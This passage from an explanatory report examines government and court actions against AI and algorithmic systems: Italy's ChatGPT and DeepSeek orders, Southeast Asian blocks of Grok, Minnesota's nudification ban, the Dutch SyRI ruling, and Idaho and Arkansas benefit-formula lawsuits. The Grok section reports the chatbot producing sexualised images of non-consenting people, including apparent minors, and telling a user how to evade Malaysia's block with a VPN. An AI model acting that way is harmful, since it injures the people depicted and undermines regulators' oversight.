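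Two months after ChatGPT returned, the share prices of exposed companies had shown no notable recovery. They should have recovered if the four-week loss of the tool had been the only cause. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the episode damaged confidence in these companies' long-term prospects, perhaps because investors expected more regulation. The 8.7% loss would then largely reflect expectations of what Italy might do next.

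The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly. Some companies may have gained from their rivals' trouble, so the result does not mean that the Italian economy lost 9%. Bertomeu and colleagues checked whether exposed companies simply react more strongly to bad news about Italy. They found no similar pattern after the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022. They also got similar results using only British matches, a check they ran because regulators in France, Spain and Germany had begun looking into ChatGPT during April. The estimate still rests on one country and one month, and it gives large companies more weight, so unrelated news about a few of them could affect it considerably.

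The evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because it compares analysts covering the same company at the same time. Bertomeu and colleagues identified 177 analysts, about a third of them based in Italy, who covered 112 Italian companies. During the block, the likelihood that an analyst in Italy would issue a forecast fell by 10.9% relative to foreign analysts covering the same company. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened, a sign that they were less sure what the shares were worth.

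*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, concentrates on analysts and market efficiency. It adds that, judging by software that detects AI-written text, analysts in Italy used AI less during the block, and that forecasts became less accurate. This is the most direct evidence that the geoblock worked on professionals. A likely reason is that many employers forbid VPNs on their networks, so an analyst at a bank could not get round the block as easily as an independent programmer at home.

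All of these studies measure the cost of losing access. None estimates the harm that the block prevented, such as how many children were spared unsuitable answers or how many people's conversations stayed out of OpenAI's training data. A cost-benefit analysis of the Italian halt would need both, but the benefits are much harder to find in public data than the costs, which can be measured through GitHub releases and share prices. Even the largest study found little measurable loss among programmers except in the first and final weeks of the block.

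### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app was among the most popular in the world. On 28 January the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

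The Garante issued the order ten days after R1's release, whereas it had stopped ChatGPT 120 days after that service's release. But DeepSeek had less reason than OpenAI to obey. It had no office in Italy and denied that the Garante had any authority over it. The website and installed copies of the app kept working, at least at first. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate investigation into whether DeepSeek adequately warned users about false answers, which suggests that people in Italy could still use the service. American companies had also begun to offer R1 from their own servers, and anyone could download the model's weights and run a copy, which no order to DeepSeek could prevent.

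South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek with a milder request. Its data protection authority questioned the company on 31 January. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. It then followed the authority's recommendation and suspended new downloads from Korean app stores on 15 February. The website stayed online, and people who already had the app could keep using it. Because DeepSeek agreed to a recommendation, the suspension was strictly a voluntary withdrawal, not a legal halt.

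In April the Korean authority reported that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included users' prompts, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped those transfers on 10 April and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to the stores on 28 April, after 72 days. The suspension did nothing to protect existing users while it lasted, but the investigation that ran alongside it stopped a transfer that had affected all of them.

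### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, xAI's Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok often generated the images and posted them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

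Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, on 10 January 2026. Malaysia followed a day later. It had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, and the replies it received relied mainly on users reporting abuse. The Philippines announced a block on 15 January. All three governments acted after the estimated 3 million images had been created.

| Country | Block | Access restored | Days | Reason for restoring access |
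|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | 22 | Written commitments from X, subject to monitoring |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 | Additional safety measures by X |
| Philippines | 15 January | 21 January | 6 | A commitment to remove the image-manipulation tools |

The blocks were incomplete from the start. The *Guardian* found that people in Malaysia and Indonesia could still use Grok through X, which neither country had blocked. Grok's account on X replied to one user that Malaysia's DNS block was easy to bypass with a VPN or a change of settings. Like Italy's geoblock of ChatGPT, the blocks did not restrict users in other countries, so they could not protect a woman in Jakarta if someone abroad uploaded her photograph.

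xAI changed Grok in two stages. On 9 January, before any of the blocks, it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app still offered it free. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to geoblock the generation of such images wherever they were illegal.

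The Asian blocks may have contributed to the second change, but xAI was also under pressure elsewhere. Britain's communications regulator had opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. The commitments that the three governments obtained before restoring access are easier to attribute to the blocks.

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok by giving it photographs of themselves and one another and asking for sexualised versions, often stating that the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. On 27 and 28 January, after the Philippines and Malaysia had restored access, it complied with 29 of 43. Grok's public account on X had become much more restrictive, but the chatbot had not. Because the reporters were not in Southeast Asia, the tests can't show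 whether xAI kept its promises there. They do show that the function still worked elsewhere, so any protection depended on a geoblock that a VPN could defeat.

### Banning the function instead of the service

The three Asian governments objected to one thing Grok did, but their blocks also cut off people who used it for homework or translation. Minnesota's law against "nudification", in force from 1 August 2026, is much narrower. It leaves chatbots online and only bars companies from letting users digitally undress identifiable people. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the bill passed the state Senate unanimously and only one House member did not support it.

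A ban on one function can be much more precise than a block on a whole service, but it is harder to obey. A company can geoblock a country with a simple rule, whereas complying with Minnesota's law requires it to recognize forbidden images among a huge number of permitted ones. According to Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, the law also imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable even if it neither intended nor knew about the violation. At up to $500,000 per violation, 2,000 images that got past a filter could cost $1 billion. Victims can also sue for damages.

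Such penalties give a company good reason to switch off more than the law requires. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that xAI told the district court it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because it feared fines. The function ban would then also lead to a geoblock, but only of a few features rather than the whole chatbot. The block would probably miss some users in Minnesota, because IP addresses identify a user's state less reliably than their country.

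xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee of the US Constitution, because it restricts images according to their content and covers too much lawful expression. If the ban applies even when the person in the photograph agrees, as its wording suggests, that argument has some force. The company also maintains that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. It has started suing users who, it alleges, evade them, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The Reuters tests from January sit badly with the word "rigorous", although xAI may have improved the tool since then. Minnesota's answer is that it adopted the law because products like Grok's generate a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material.

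On 4 September, District Judge Donovan Frank let the law stand temporarily, calling the constitutional issues complex and leaving them for later. AI Challenge Watch notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. The state has asked him to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that xAI lacks standing and that the law is constitutional. He had postponed the hearing on that motion at the request of both sides.

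On 2 October, after the law had been in force for 62 days, the Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, granted xAI the injunction that Frank had refused. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny, citing CBS, so neither court has explained whether Minnesota may ban the function at all.

It is also unclear whether the pause protects companies other than xAI. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* and MPR News both describe the law itself as on hold, but xAI had asked the district court only to stop Minnesota from enforcing the law against xAI. Other makers of nudification tools would be taking a risk if they relied on the pause.

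The attorney general's office disagreed strongly with the decision and promised to keep defending the law. The appeal was still pending on 4 November. Kosseff thinks the appeal may settle what an AI company must have known or intended before a state can hold it liable for what its users create.

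## The Dutch SyRI ruling and what replaced the system

The Dutch case concerned a government system, whereas Italy, Indonesia and Minnesota acted against companies. SyRI (System Risk Indication) picked out people to investigate for possible welfare or tax fraud. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague declared that the legislation behind it had no binding effect. The court did not order anyone to stop using SyRI, though many reports said it did. The government gave it up anyway, but kept using linked data to check poor neighbourhoods under a provision the court had left in force.

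### From linked records to risk reports

SyRI grew out of fraud teams that Dutch agencies had run together since 2003. In one early project, officials used water bills to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. An amendment in force from 1 January 2014 gave this work a firmer legal basis, and a decree that September set out the details. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had major objections, as Vervloesem (2020) recounts in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*. According to a commentary on OpenGlobalRights, parliament passed the law without meaningful debate, and several members later had trouble remembering their part in it.

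The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the English text of the judgment, sets out the procedure:

1. Two or more public bodies asked the minister of social affairs to run SyRI for a particular project. They could include municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate.
2. A steering group made up of these bodies, the police and prosecutors advised the minister, who announced the project in the government gazette.
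3. A foundation, the Inlichtingenbureau, merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
4. The foundation ran the coded records through a risk model. Each indicator carried points, with more for the less likely ones, and anyone whose total reached a cut-off became a potential hit.
5. The foundation decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the inspectorate, who looked for false positives and decided which cases deserved investigation.
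6. The minister sent the partners a risk report on each remaining person and kept it in a register for up to two years.

A risk report could prompt an investigation but could not justify a penalty by itself. Nobody had to tell people that a report on them existed, although they could ask to see the register.

The decree allowed 17 categories of data, covering work, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions, education, benefits, fines and whether a person had to take part in a civic integration programme. The indicators were secret, and the government had given parliament only a few examples, such as a couple who claimed benefits from separate addresses while living together, or a person who rented several garages and registered several vehicles within a short time. The government described the model as a simple decision tree that did not learn from data.

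Between 2015 and 2018, the ministry announced five SyRI projects, two in Rotterdam and one each in Eindhoven, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. At the hearing, the government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

### No known fraud cases

The clearest results come from Capelle. In written answers to parliament (Buitenweg and Van Ark, *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks) aan de Ministers van Sociale Zaken*, 2018), State Secretary Tamara van Ark reported that SyRI had flagged 137 people there, which led to a list of 41 addresses for the project team. She did not mention how many the team had investigated, but as far as she could later establish, it had investigated none.

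Van Ark's ministry gave two explanations for the failure. A draft of the project's final report blamed the flags, which mostly repeated what officials already knew or were out of date. In Buitenweg and Van Ark's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks) aan de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken* (2019), Van Ark instead blamed incorrectly filled-in data fields. In a third exchange under the same title (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2020), she conceded that her answers had been confusing. The final report had omitted the number of investigations, and she could not find out why.

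SyRI did no better elsewhere, as far as is publicly known. Rotterdam abandoned a trial in the summer of 2019, according to DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019). *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) cites press reports that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud, though the government published so little that a few cases can't be ruled out.

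A conventional joint investigation in Capelle, run without SyRI, did much better. Officials examined 113 files on suspect addresses and found no violation in 62 of them, which suggests that they found one in the other 51. This supports the government's view that agencies can catch more abuse by working together, but it also shows that they could do so without SyRI.

### The court's reasoning

Four civil society groups, a national council of benefit clients and two authors sued the state on 27 March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV later joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Appelman and colleagues explain that Dutch judges may not rule on whether an act of parliament violates the Dutch constitution, but they can refuse to apply one that conflicts with a treaty.

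Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life but disputed how serious the interference was. The court thought it considerable because the law let agencies combine a large amount of data, and because a risk report could significantly affect someone even if no investigation followed.

The court accepted that the SyRI legislation had a legitimate aim, since social security depends on public trust and fraud erodes it. The government put social security fraud at €153 million and a further category of welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest these figures. They did argue that SyRI had produced no results, but the court answered that Article 8 does not require a government to prove beforehand that a tool works. It found a pressing social need for the legislation and agreed that the state should use new technology against fraud.

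**The law did not strike a fair balance.** Interference with private life must be "necessary in a democratic society", which includes being proportionate to its aim. The court held that a state introducing new technology has a special responsibility to get this balance right. It found two main failings:

- *Secrecy.* The legislation did not reveal which facts raised a person's risk, how the model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it. The court itself could not check the government's account. Someone with a risk report had no realistic way to contest it, and nobody outside could tell whether the model was biased.
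- *Weak limits on data.* The judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not use. Each agency judged only whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body considered the combined effect before a project began. The steering group could not fill this role, because its advice was not binding and its members had an interest in catching fraud.

The court did not rule that risk profiling is always unlawful. It accepted earlier Dutch judgments that had allowed agencies to compare smaller sets of data using objective criteria. It also did not require the government to publish every indicator. Other safeguards might have made up for some secrecy, so a redesigned SyRI could in principle have been lawful.

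### What the court rejected or left open

The claimants had called SyRI a dragnet that collected data at random. The court disagreed, because the decree listed the permitted categories of data, however broad they were. It accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI was not using deep learning or data mining at the time, but noted that the legislation would allow both.

The claimants also argued that a risk report was an automated decision of the kind that Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits. The judges found that a report significantly affected the person, which is one element of Article 22, but did not decide whether the analysts' review was enough human involvement to avoid the prohibition. They also left open whether SyRI broke other specific GDPR rules or the Convention rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. They did not decide whether the SyRI law was clear and accessible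 enough to count as a legal basis, an earlier step in the Article 8 test, because the law failed a later step.

On discrimination, the court found a risk but no violation. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had told the judges that SyRI discriminated against poor people and minorities. They agreed that the system might make biased connections based on low income or an immigrant background, and that its secrecy made this impossible to check. But they did not think that using SyRI only in problem districts was necessarily disproportionate, and the claimants had not invoked the Convention's separate ban on discrimination. Appelman and colleagues object that the court's approach treats discrimination as a technical fault that more transparency could fix. Their objection seems right, since a published model can still send inspectors only to poor streets.

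### Did the court order a halt?

The claimants asked for much more than they received:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Declare the SyRI provisions non-binding | Granted for Section 65 of the act and Chapter 5a of the decree |
| Rule that SyRI and its data processing were unlawful | Dismissed, since the claimants had nothing more to gain from it |
| Rule that the tax authority had breached its duty of confidentiality | Dismissed |
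| Order the state to disclose two risk models | Dismissed, partly because an administrative court could hear such a request |
| Rule that the foundation lacked a required data processing agreement | Dismissed |
| Forbid the state to process personal data in SyRI, or at least the two authors' data | Not assessed |
| Order the state to destroy all SyRI data | Dismissed as too general |

The request for a prohibition came closest to seeking an order to stop SyRI. The judges read it as concerning only the two authors, whom they had already excluded from the case because nothing suggested that SyRI had processed their data. The judges therefore never considered a general ban.

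The court declared in the operative part of its judgment that Section 65 and Chapter 5a "have no binding effect" for the four remaining groups and the people they represent. One of these groups, Privacy First, represents everyone in the Netherlands, so the limitation meant little in practice. The court's only order to the state was to pay €3,250.51 in costs.

The SyRI ruling was declaratory, but many accounts described it less carefully. NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021) described the court as having banned the use of SyRI, and OpenGlobalRights wrote that it had stopped the system. In practice the ruling did end SyRI's use, because the ministry needed a legal basis to combine people's records and the judges had removed it.

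The government formally responded 78 days later. In *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, Van Ark accepted that officials could no longer use SyRI in its existing form. She added that no projects were running, that no agency had requested a new one for some time, and that she would refuse any request that came. The ruling thus prevented future projects but interrupted almost no existing work.

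Van Ark decided not to appeal, partly because SyRI had not proved to be an efficient and effective tool. The claimants had made the same argument, but the judges had rejected it as a legal objection. She still wanted a replacement with better privacy safeguards, and noted that the court had accepted the use of algorithms against fraud. Without an appeal, no higher court would review the judgment, so the government also avoided a more authoritative defeat.

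The court ruled more than six years after the 2014 amendment took effect. The claimants sued after 1,546 days, and the ruling came 680 days later. They did not request an interim order. By comparison, the Garante acted against ChatGPT 120 days after its release. The SyRI ruling also brought no compensation, unlike some court orders won by American benefit claimants.

### The neighbourhood checks continued

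The court had separately examined Section 64 of the same act, which lets agencies exchange data for joint projects against fraud without SyRI, and found no violation. The 113 files in Capelle came from such a project. In her April 2020 letter, Van Ark said that risk-based supervision and the steering group's work had to continue.

*The Algorithm Addiction*, a 2022 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, revealed that agencies had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods for data-driven profiling. In Overvecht, a district of Utrecht, the city and national benefit, tax and employment agencies together analysed records that included water and electricity use, bank accounts, debts and relationships. One risk indicator was being a single mother who had had a baby while on welfare. Some project plans mentioned a risk model from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had falsely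 accused thousands of parents of fraud.

Officials in Zaandam, near Amsterdam, picked out one apartment building. A mother of three who lived there told Lighthouse Reports that inspectors had searched the family's laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair.

Lighthouse Reports described this as SyRI returning "despite ban". That overstates the ruling, because the court had not banned SyRI and had left Section 64 alone. But many of the court's objections applied to these projects too, especially those about secret indicators and the linking of large amounts of data about people under no suspicion. An injunction covering similar systems would have given the claimants a way to bring the new projects back before the judges. Because the court issued only a declaration about two sets of provisions, they would probably have needed another lawsuit.

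Two ministers made a reasonable case for working this way in *Brief van de Ministers van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid en voor Armoedebeleid* (2023), which the Tweede Kamer published. They argued that a joint check spares people separate visits from several agencies, that municipalities often combine enforcement with care and support, and that the steering group also wanted to find people who were missing out on benefits. When researchers later presented the steering group's aims to focus groups, most participants supported the idea, but many could not tell from the official language what the steering group did.

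The same ministers announced that the agencies would start no new neighbourhood projects until they had finished a new privacy assessment, but that existing projects would continue. Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust* presents this as a halt to all such projects, although the existing ones had not yet stopped. Social affairs minister Van Hijum told parliament in *Onderzoeken uitgevoerd ten behoeve van de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024) that the remaining projects had ended by November 2024. He promised to start no more while the steering group was still acting on the findings of an outside review. The review had found that the steering group did too little to prevent discrimination and could not detect during a project whether the selection criteria were flagging too many people from one group.

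The government began the pause more than three and a half years after the judgment, following press investigations and a consultancy's evaluation of the steering group. Because the pause was voluntary, the government can end it without asking a court.

The ruling did not cover municipalities' own tools. NL Times counted at least 25 municipalities that were profiling residents in early 2021, several of them to select welfare recipients for further checks. However, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*, the employment agency reviewed its fraud systems because of the judgment, and many municipal councils began to question local ones. The tax authority also shut down a system, but only after the data protection authority had investigated it.

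### "Super SyRI"

Soon after the ruling, the government proposed a law on data sharing between authorities, the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (WGS), which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". By 25 May 2020, the SyRI claimants had written to the cabinet about the bill, reminding ministers that the cabinet had chosen not to appeal the ruling (Platform Burgerrechten, *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2020). OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* reports that rights groups warned of "arbitrary data surveillance" because the bill would let public agencies and private parties analyse even larger pools of data than SyRI had used.

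Parliament adopted the law in June 2024, after several amendments, and it took effect on 1 March 2025. The Dutch government's *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) lists the four existing partnerships the law covers, which deal with organised crime, the integrity of the financial sector, hidden criminal assets, and complex cases such as domestic violence. The steering group behind SyRI is not among them, and ordinary welfare fraud is not their main purpose.

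The nickname is therefore misleading about what the law does now, though it would be less so if the government expanded the law. The version that Appelman and colleagues examined in 2021 allowed the government to add partnerships in other fields, including social welfare, by decree. They argued that such a broad law is hard to reconcile with the special responsibility the court had described, because parliament would not debate each system in detail. A second act, Staatsblad's *Wet van 26 juni 2024 tot wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door* (2024), partly addresses this concern by guaranteeing parliament a role before the government adds a partnership. The trade publication Computable also reports that people will be notified when the partners exchange their data, which SyRI's rules had not required.

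### Influence abroad and the Dutch position in 2026

Outside the Netherlands, the ruling has mainly served as an example for campaigners and academics. Soon after the judgment, OpenGlobalRights predicted that it would have influence far beyond the country. Appelman and colleagues call it a landmark because it was one of the first times a court had used Article 8 to halt an automated welfare system. It is harder to find a foreign court that has stopped a system because of the ruling. A Dutch trial court's reading of the Convention does not bind courts in other countries, and no appeal court has endorsed this one. The judges also used data protection principles from EU law to interpret Article 8, which Appelman and colleagues consider poorly justified. Courts in Convention countries outside the EU would have good reason to hesitate before following the ruling.

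Profiling has grown in the Netherlands. On 7 May 2026 a subcommittee of the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, an official advisory body, called on the government to end its current uses of data-driven profiling. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee, explains in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that profiling appeals to agencies because it promises to catch many offenders with few staff. He considers its effectiveness unproven and says research shows that random checks are at least as effective.

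That can't be true of every risk model, since a good one should find more violations per visit than random selection and so disturb fewer honest people. An agency can test whether its model does this by checking a random sample alongside the people the model selects. The subcommittee recommends requiring the government to show that profiling works and does not discriminate before using it again, but the recommendation is not binding. The Hague court did not require proof of effectiveness in 2020.

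## Court orders against algorithms that cut benefits

Unlike the SyRI claimants, who objected mainly to what a system might do to people, disabled people in Idaho and Arkansas sued after formulas had already cut their care. Courts granted them interim orders within 16 days, but those first orders covered only 19 people in total. Everyone else in the two programmes waited longer for protection, another 15 months in Arkansas and more than two years in Idaho.

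### Idaho's budget formula

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for some Idaho adults with developmental disabilities to live at home instead of in an institution. The state's health department sets a yearly budget for each of them. In July 2013, 3,288 people took part, according to the federal appeals court's ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Ninth Circuit, 2015).

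The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the department calculated a person's budget. An assessor visited the person, usually with a relative or guardian present, and ticked boxes on a six-page form covering topics such as eyesight, feeding, dressing and living situation. The assessor then entered the answers into software that started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted a set amount for each answer. For a woman known as K.C., the fixed sum in 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

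The department changed the formula in July 2011. It cut the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, began to count living situation, and stopped counting whether a person needed help to move around. Living situation could add back some of the roughly $30,000 cut from the constant, but many budgets still fell that autumn. The notices gave only the new figure, without a reason for the change.

The department also kept the formula secret. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the claimants, says on its page *K.W. v. Armstrong* that officials called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets". Another lawyer for the claimants told Courthouse News that the department refused to show anyone the formula until the claimants sued.

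### Stopping the cuts and leaving the tool in use

Twelve people sued on 18 January 2012 and asked for a restraining order the next day. Judge B. Lynn Winmill granted it on 3 February, and on 12 March he issued a preliminary injunction that both sides had agreed to. The department had to restore the plaintiffs' earlier services and could not reduce them again until it had sent a court-approved notice and offered a fair hearing.

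The legal ground was due process. The US Constitution forbids states from taking property without a fair procedure, and American courts treat a benefit someone already receives as a kind of property. Medicaid's own rules also require the state to give reasons when it reduces services. Someone who doesn't know why their budget fell can't argue that the reduction was a mistake. The claimants could therefore win an interim order without first proving that the formula was wrong, which would have been very difficult while it was secret.

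The plaintiffs did not ask the court to protect everyone in the programme until 17 May 2013, and Judge Winmill granted the request on 25 March 2014. The ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* (2014) describes a 26-year-old man who needed help to feed himself and whose assistance the state had cut by 27%. The department appealed against the wider injunction and lost in June 2015.

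The injunction was unusually well targeted because it stopped the reductions but let the department keep calculating budgets with the same tool. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains to participants that each person keeps the highest budget they have received since 1 July 2011. Anyone whose budget the formula had raised therefore kept the increase.

### What the claimants found in the formula

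By 2016 the claimants had seen the formula and the data behind it. The department had started with 3,512 participants' records from 2009 and 2010, but its statistical software had used only 733. Many of the others had identity numbers that matched nobody, missing assessments or impossible figures, including one budget of $24 million. Winmill put the unused share at 66% of the original sample, but it was 79%. His figure seems to leave out about 1,300 records that the department had discarded at the first step.

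The department's staff estimated that the tool gave between 10% and 15% of participants too little. In its defence, the department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill correctly answered that hundreds of people could still have too little. He also noted that staff had increased 62% of the tool's budgets that they reviewed by hand. People who expected to gain were probably more likely to get a review, so this isn't an error rate for the whole programme. The department had since abolished those reviews.

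The department had never checked how many budgets were too low. A manager testified that it had always intended to test the tool regularly, but had received legal advice to stop any testing or improvement during the lawsuit. This delayed the repair of the formula, which the lawsuit was supposed to bring about.

Errors were so common that appeals mattered a great deal, but the appeals process worked badly. A person had to show that a higher budget was necessary for "health and safety", which nobody had defined. If the first review failed, the department gave no reasons. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the department did not specifically pay anyone to help with an appeal. Participants could look at the scoring booklet behind their assessment but could not use it at a hearing, because a publisher held the copyright and feared losing sales.

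Winmill weighed what participants stood to lose and the risk of error against the cost of better procedures. On 28 March 2016 he ruled that the tool's unreliability "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", but he did not ban it. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to correct the formula, and he thought a solution they agreed on would be far better than one he imposed. He gave the department 90 days to file plans for improving and testing the tool, making the booklet available, defining "health and safety" and finding every participant a suitable representative.

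### A replacement that never arrived

The parties settled, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised a new tool and aimed to have it ready in two years. It missed that target and a later court deadline of June 2022.

The department had picked the Supports Intensity Scale as its assessment, on the advice of a working group that included the claimants' lawyers. The lawyers later asked to see the user's manual, but the association that publishes the scale refused to release it. In August 2023, Judge Dale ruled that participants must be able to get the manual, or information from it, in some budget appeals (Idaho Business Review, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, 2023). The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) quotes the court's view that hiding it "defies logic". The publisher then stopped working with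 Idaho, and the department had to start over in choosing an assessment.

On 31 March 2025, Winmill held the department in contempt of court. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) accepts that the department had chosen the scale reasonably and had worked hard. But the department had decided on its own to postpone the new tool until some federal funding conditions expired, instead of asking for a later deadline. As a penalty, Winmill ordered it to pay the claimants' lawyers for one year of monitoring. He refused to reduce the old tool's control over budgets in the meantime, because he thought the extra work would delay the new one. After 13 years on the case, he had concluded that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

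The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare posted its final recommendation for an assessment tool in February 2026 and notices about a pilot on 21 October. Idaho still seems to be testing the replacement more than 15 years after the formula changed. The interim budget arrangement, which began as a stopgap for twelve people, has been the participants' main protection.

### Arkansas replaces its nurses' judgment

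Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing, eating and moving about. For about 17 years, state nurses decided how many hours each person needed, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In January 2016, the state switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). It used the answers to a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed weekly allowance, ranging from 6 to 81 hours. Nurses could not change a tier they thought was wrong.

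The state had reasonable grounds for the switch, since two nurses can disagree about the same patient and the Arkansas Department of Human Services recalls that federal officials approved the programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. According to the claimants' account of the state's data, by May 2016 the new method had reduced hours for 47% of people and increased them for 43%. But the seven people who later sued in state court, all with severe disabilities, had lost an average of 43% of their hours. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours a week to 19.

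Two people first sued in federal court in 2016, in the case that became *Jacobs v. Gillespie*. On 5 July, in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas declined to stop the assessment tool or the programme in general. On 1 November, the court found for one of the two, Ethel Jacobs, on her claims about inadequate notice and gave her a permanent injunction, but it rejected her argument that the state lacked ascertainable standards for deciding on care. The algorithm stayed in use for everyone else.

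### The faulty notice

The seven claimants filed their case in state court on 26 January 2017 and relied on Arkansas's rulemaking procedure. Before a state agency adopts a rule, it must publish a notice that describes the rule's substance or subject and allow 30 days for comments. A rule adopted without substantial compliance with these requirements is invalid.

The department's 2015 notice mentioned the merger of two care programmes and a pay rate increase from $4.19 to $4.50 per quarter-hour. It did not mention RUGs, which appeared only in the 242 pages that came with it. A letter to beneficiaries promised "the same services". At the hearing, a senior official admitted that the notice had omitted RUGs.

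Judge Wendell Griffen granted a restraining order on 7 February 2017. Arkansas courts apply only two parts of the four-part federal test, irreparable harm and likely success. Jones testified that while the cut was in effect she had gone without food because she could not prepare meals, and had been left in soiled clothing. The others gave similar accounts in writing. Because the harm had already happened, Griffen did not have to predict it. The state supreme court upheld the order unanimously in November. But it had paused the rest of the case during the appeal, so the order still protected only seven people in a programme of about 8,800, a figure given in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

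On 14 May 2018, Griffen barred the department from using RUGs for anyone in Arkansas until it had properly adopted a rule. The ruling rested on this procedural failure and would have applied even to a flawless algorithm. The claimants' lawyers had separately discovered that the state's software mishandled cerebral palsy, an error that had mostly reduced people's hours.

### The emergency rule

The department responded within days by adopting an emergency rule that would let it keep using the algorithm. On 21 May Griffen again ordered it to stop. Two days later, after suspending the emergency rule, he held the department in contempt, as the Associated Press (2018) reported. By 8 June the department had filed a notice of appeal against the statewide ban, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

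The state supreme court later overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. The majority held that the department had complied with the order of 14 May by adopting the emergency rule, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. That reading fits the order's wording, because Griffen had banned RUGs only until there was a valid rule. It is less convincing as a way to protect the public, because a poor notice had deprived people of their chance to object in 2015, and an emergency rule gave them little more opportunity.

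The department then adopted a new rule through the ordinary process, and the lower court had dissolved the injunction by the time the Arkansas Supreme Court decided the appeal in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) on 11 April 2019. A replacement assessment had started on 1 January 2019. *Elder v. Putnam* (2021) describes a nurse employed by the contractor Optum asking the questions and an algorithm placing people in tiers to determine who is eligible. The department then allocates services through an individual care plan. Arkansas thus kept an algorithm, though apparently not one that converts a tier directly into a number of hours.

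| | Idaho | Arkansas (state case) |
|---|---|---|
| New formula | July 2011 | January 2016 |
| Lawsuit | 18 January 2012 | 26 January 2017 |
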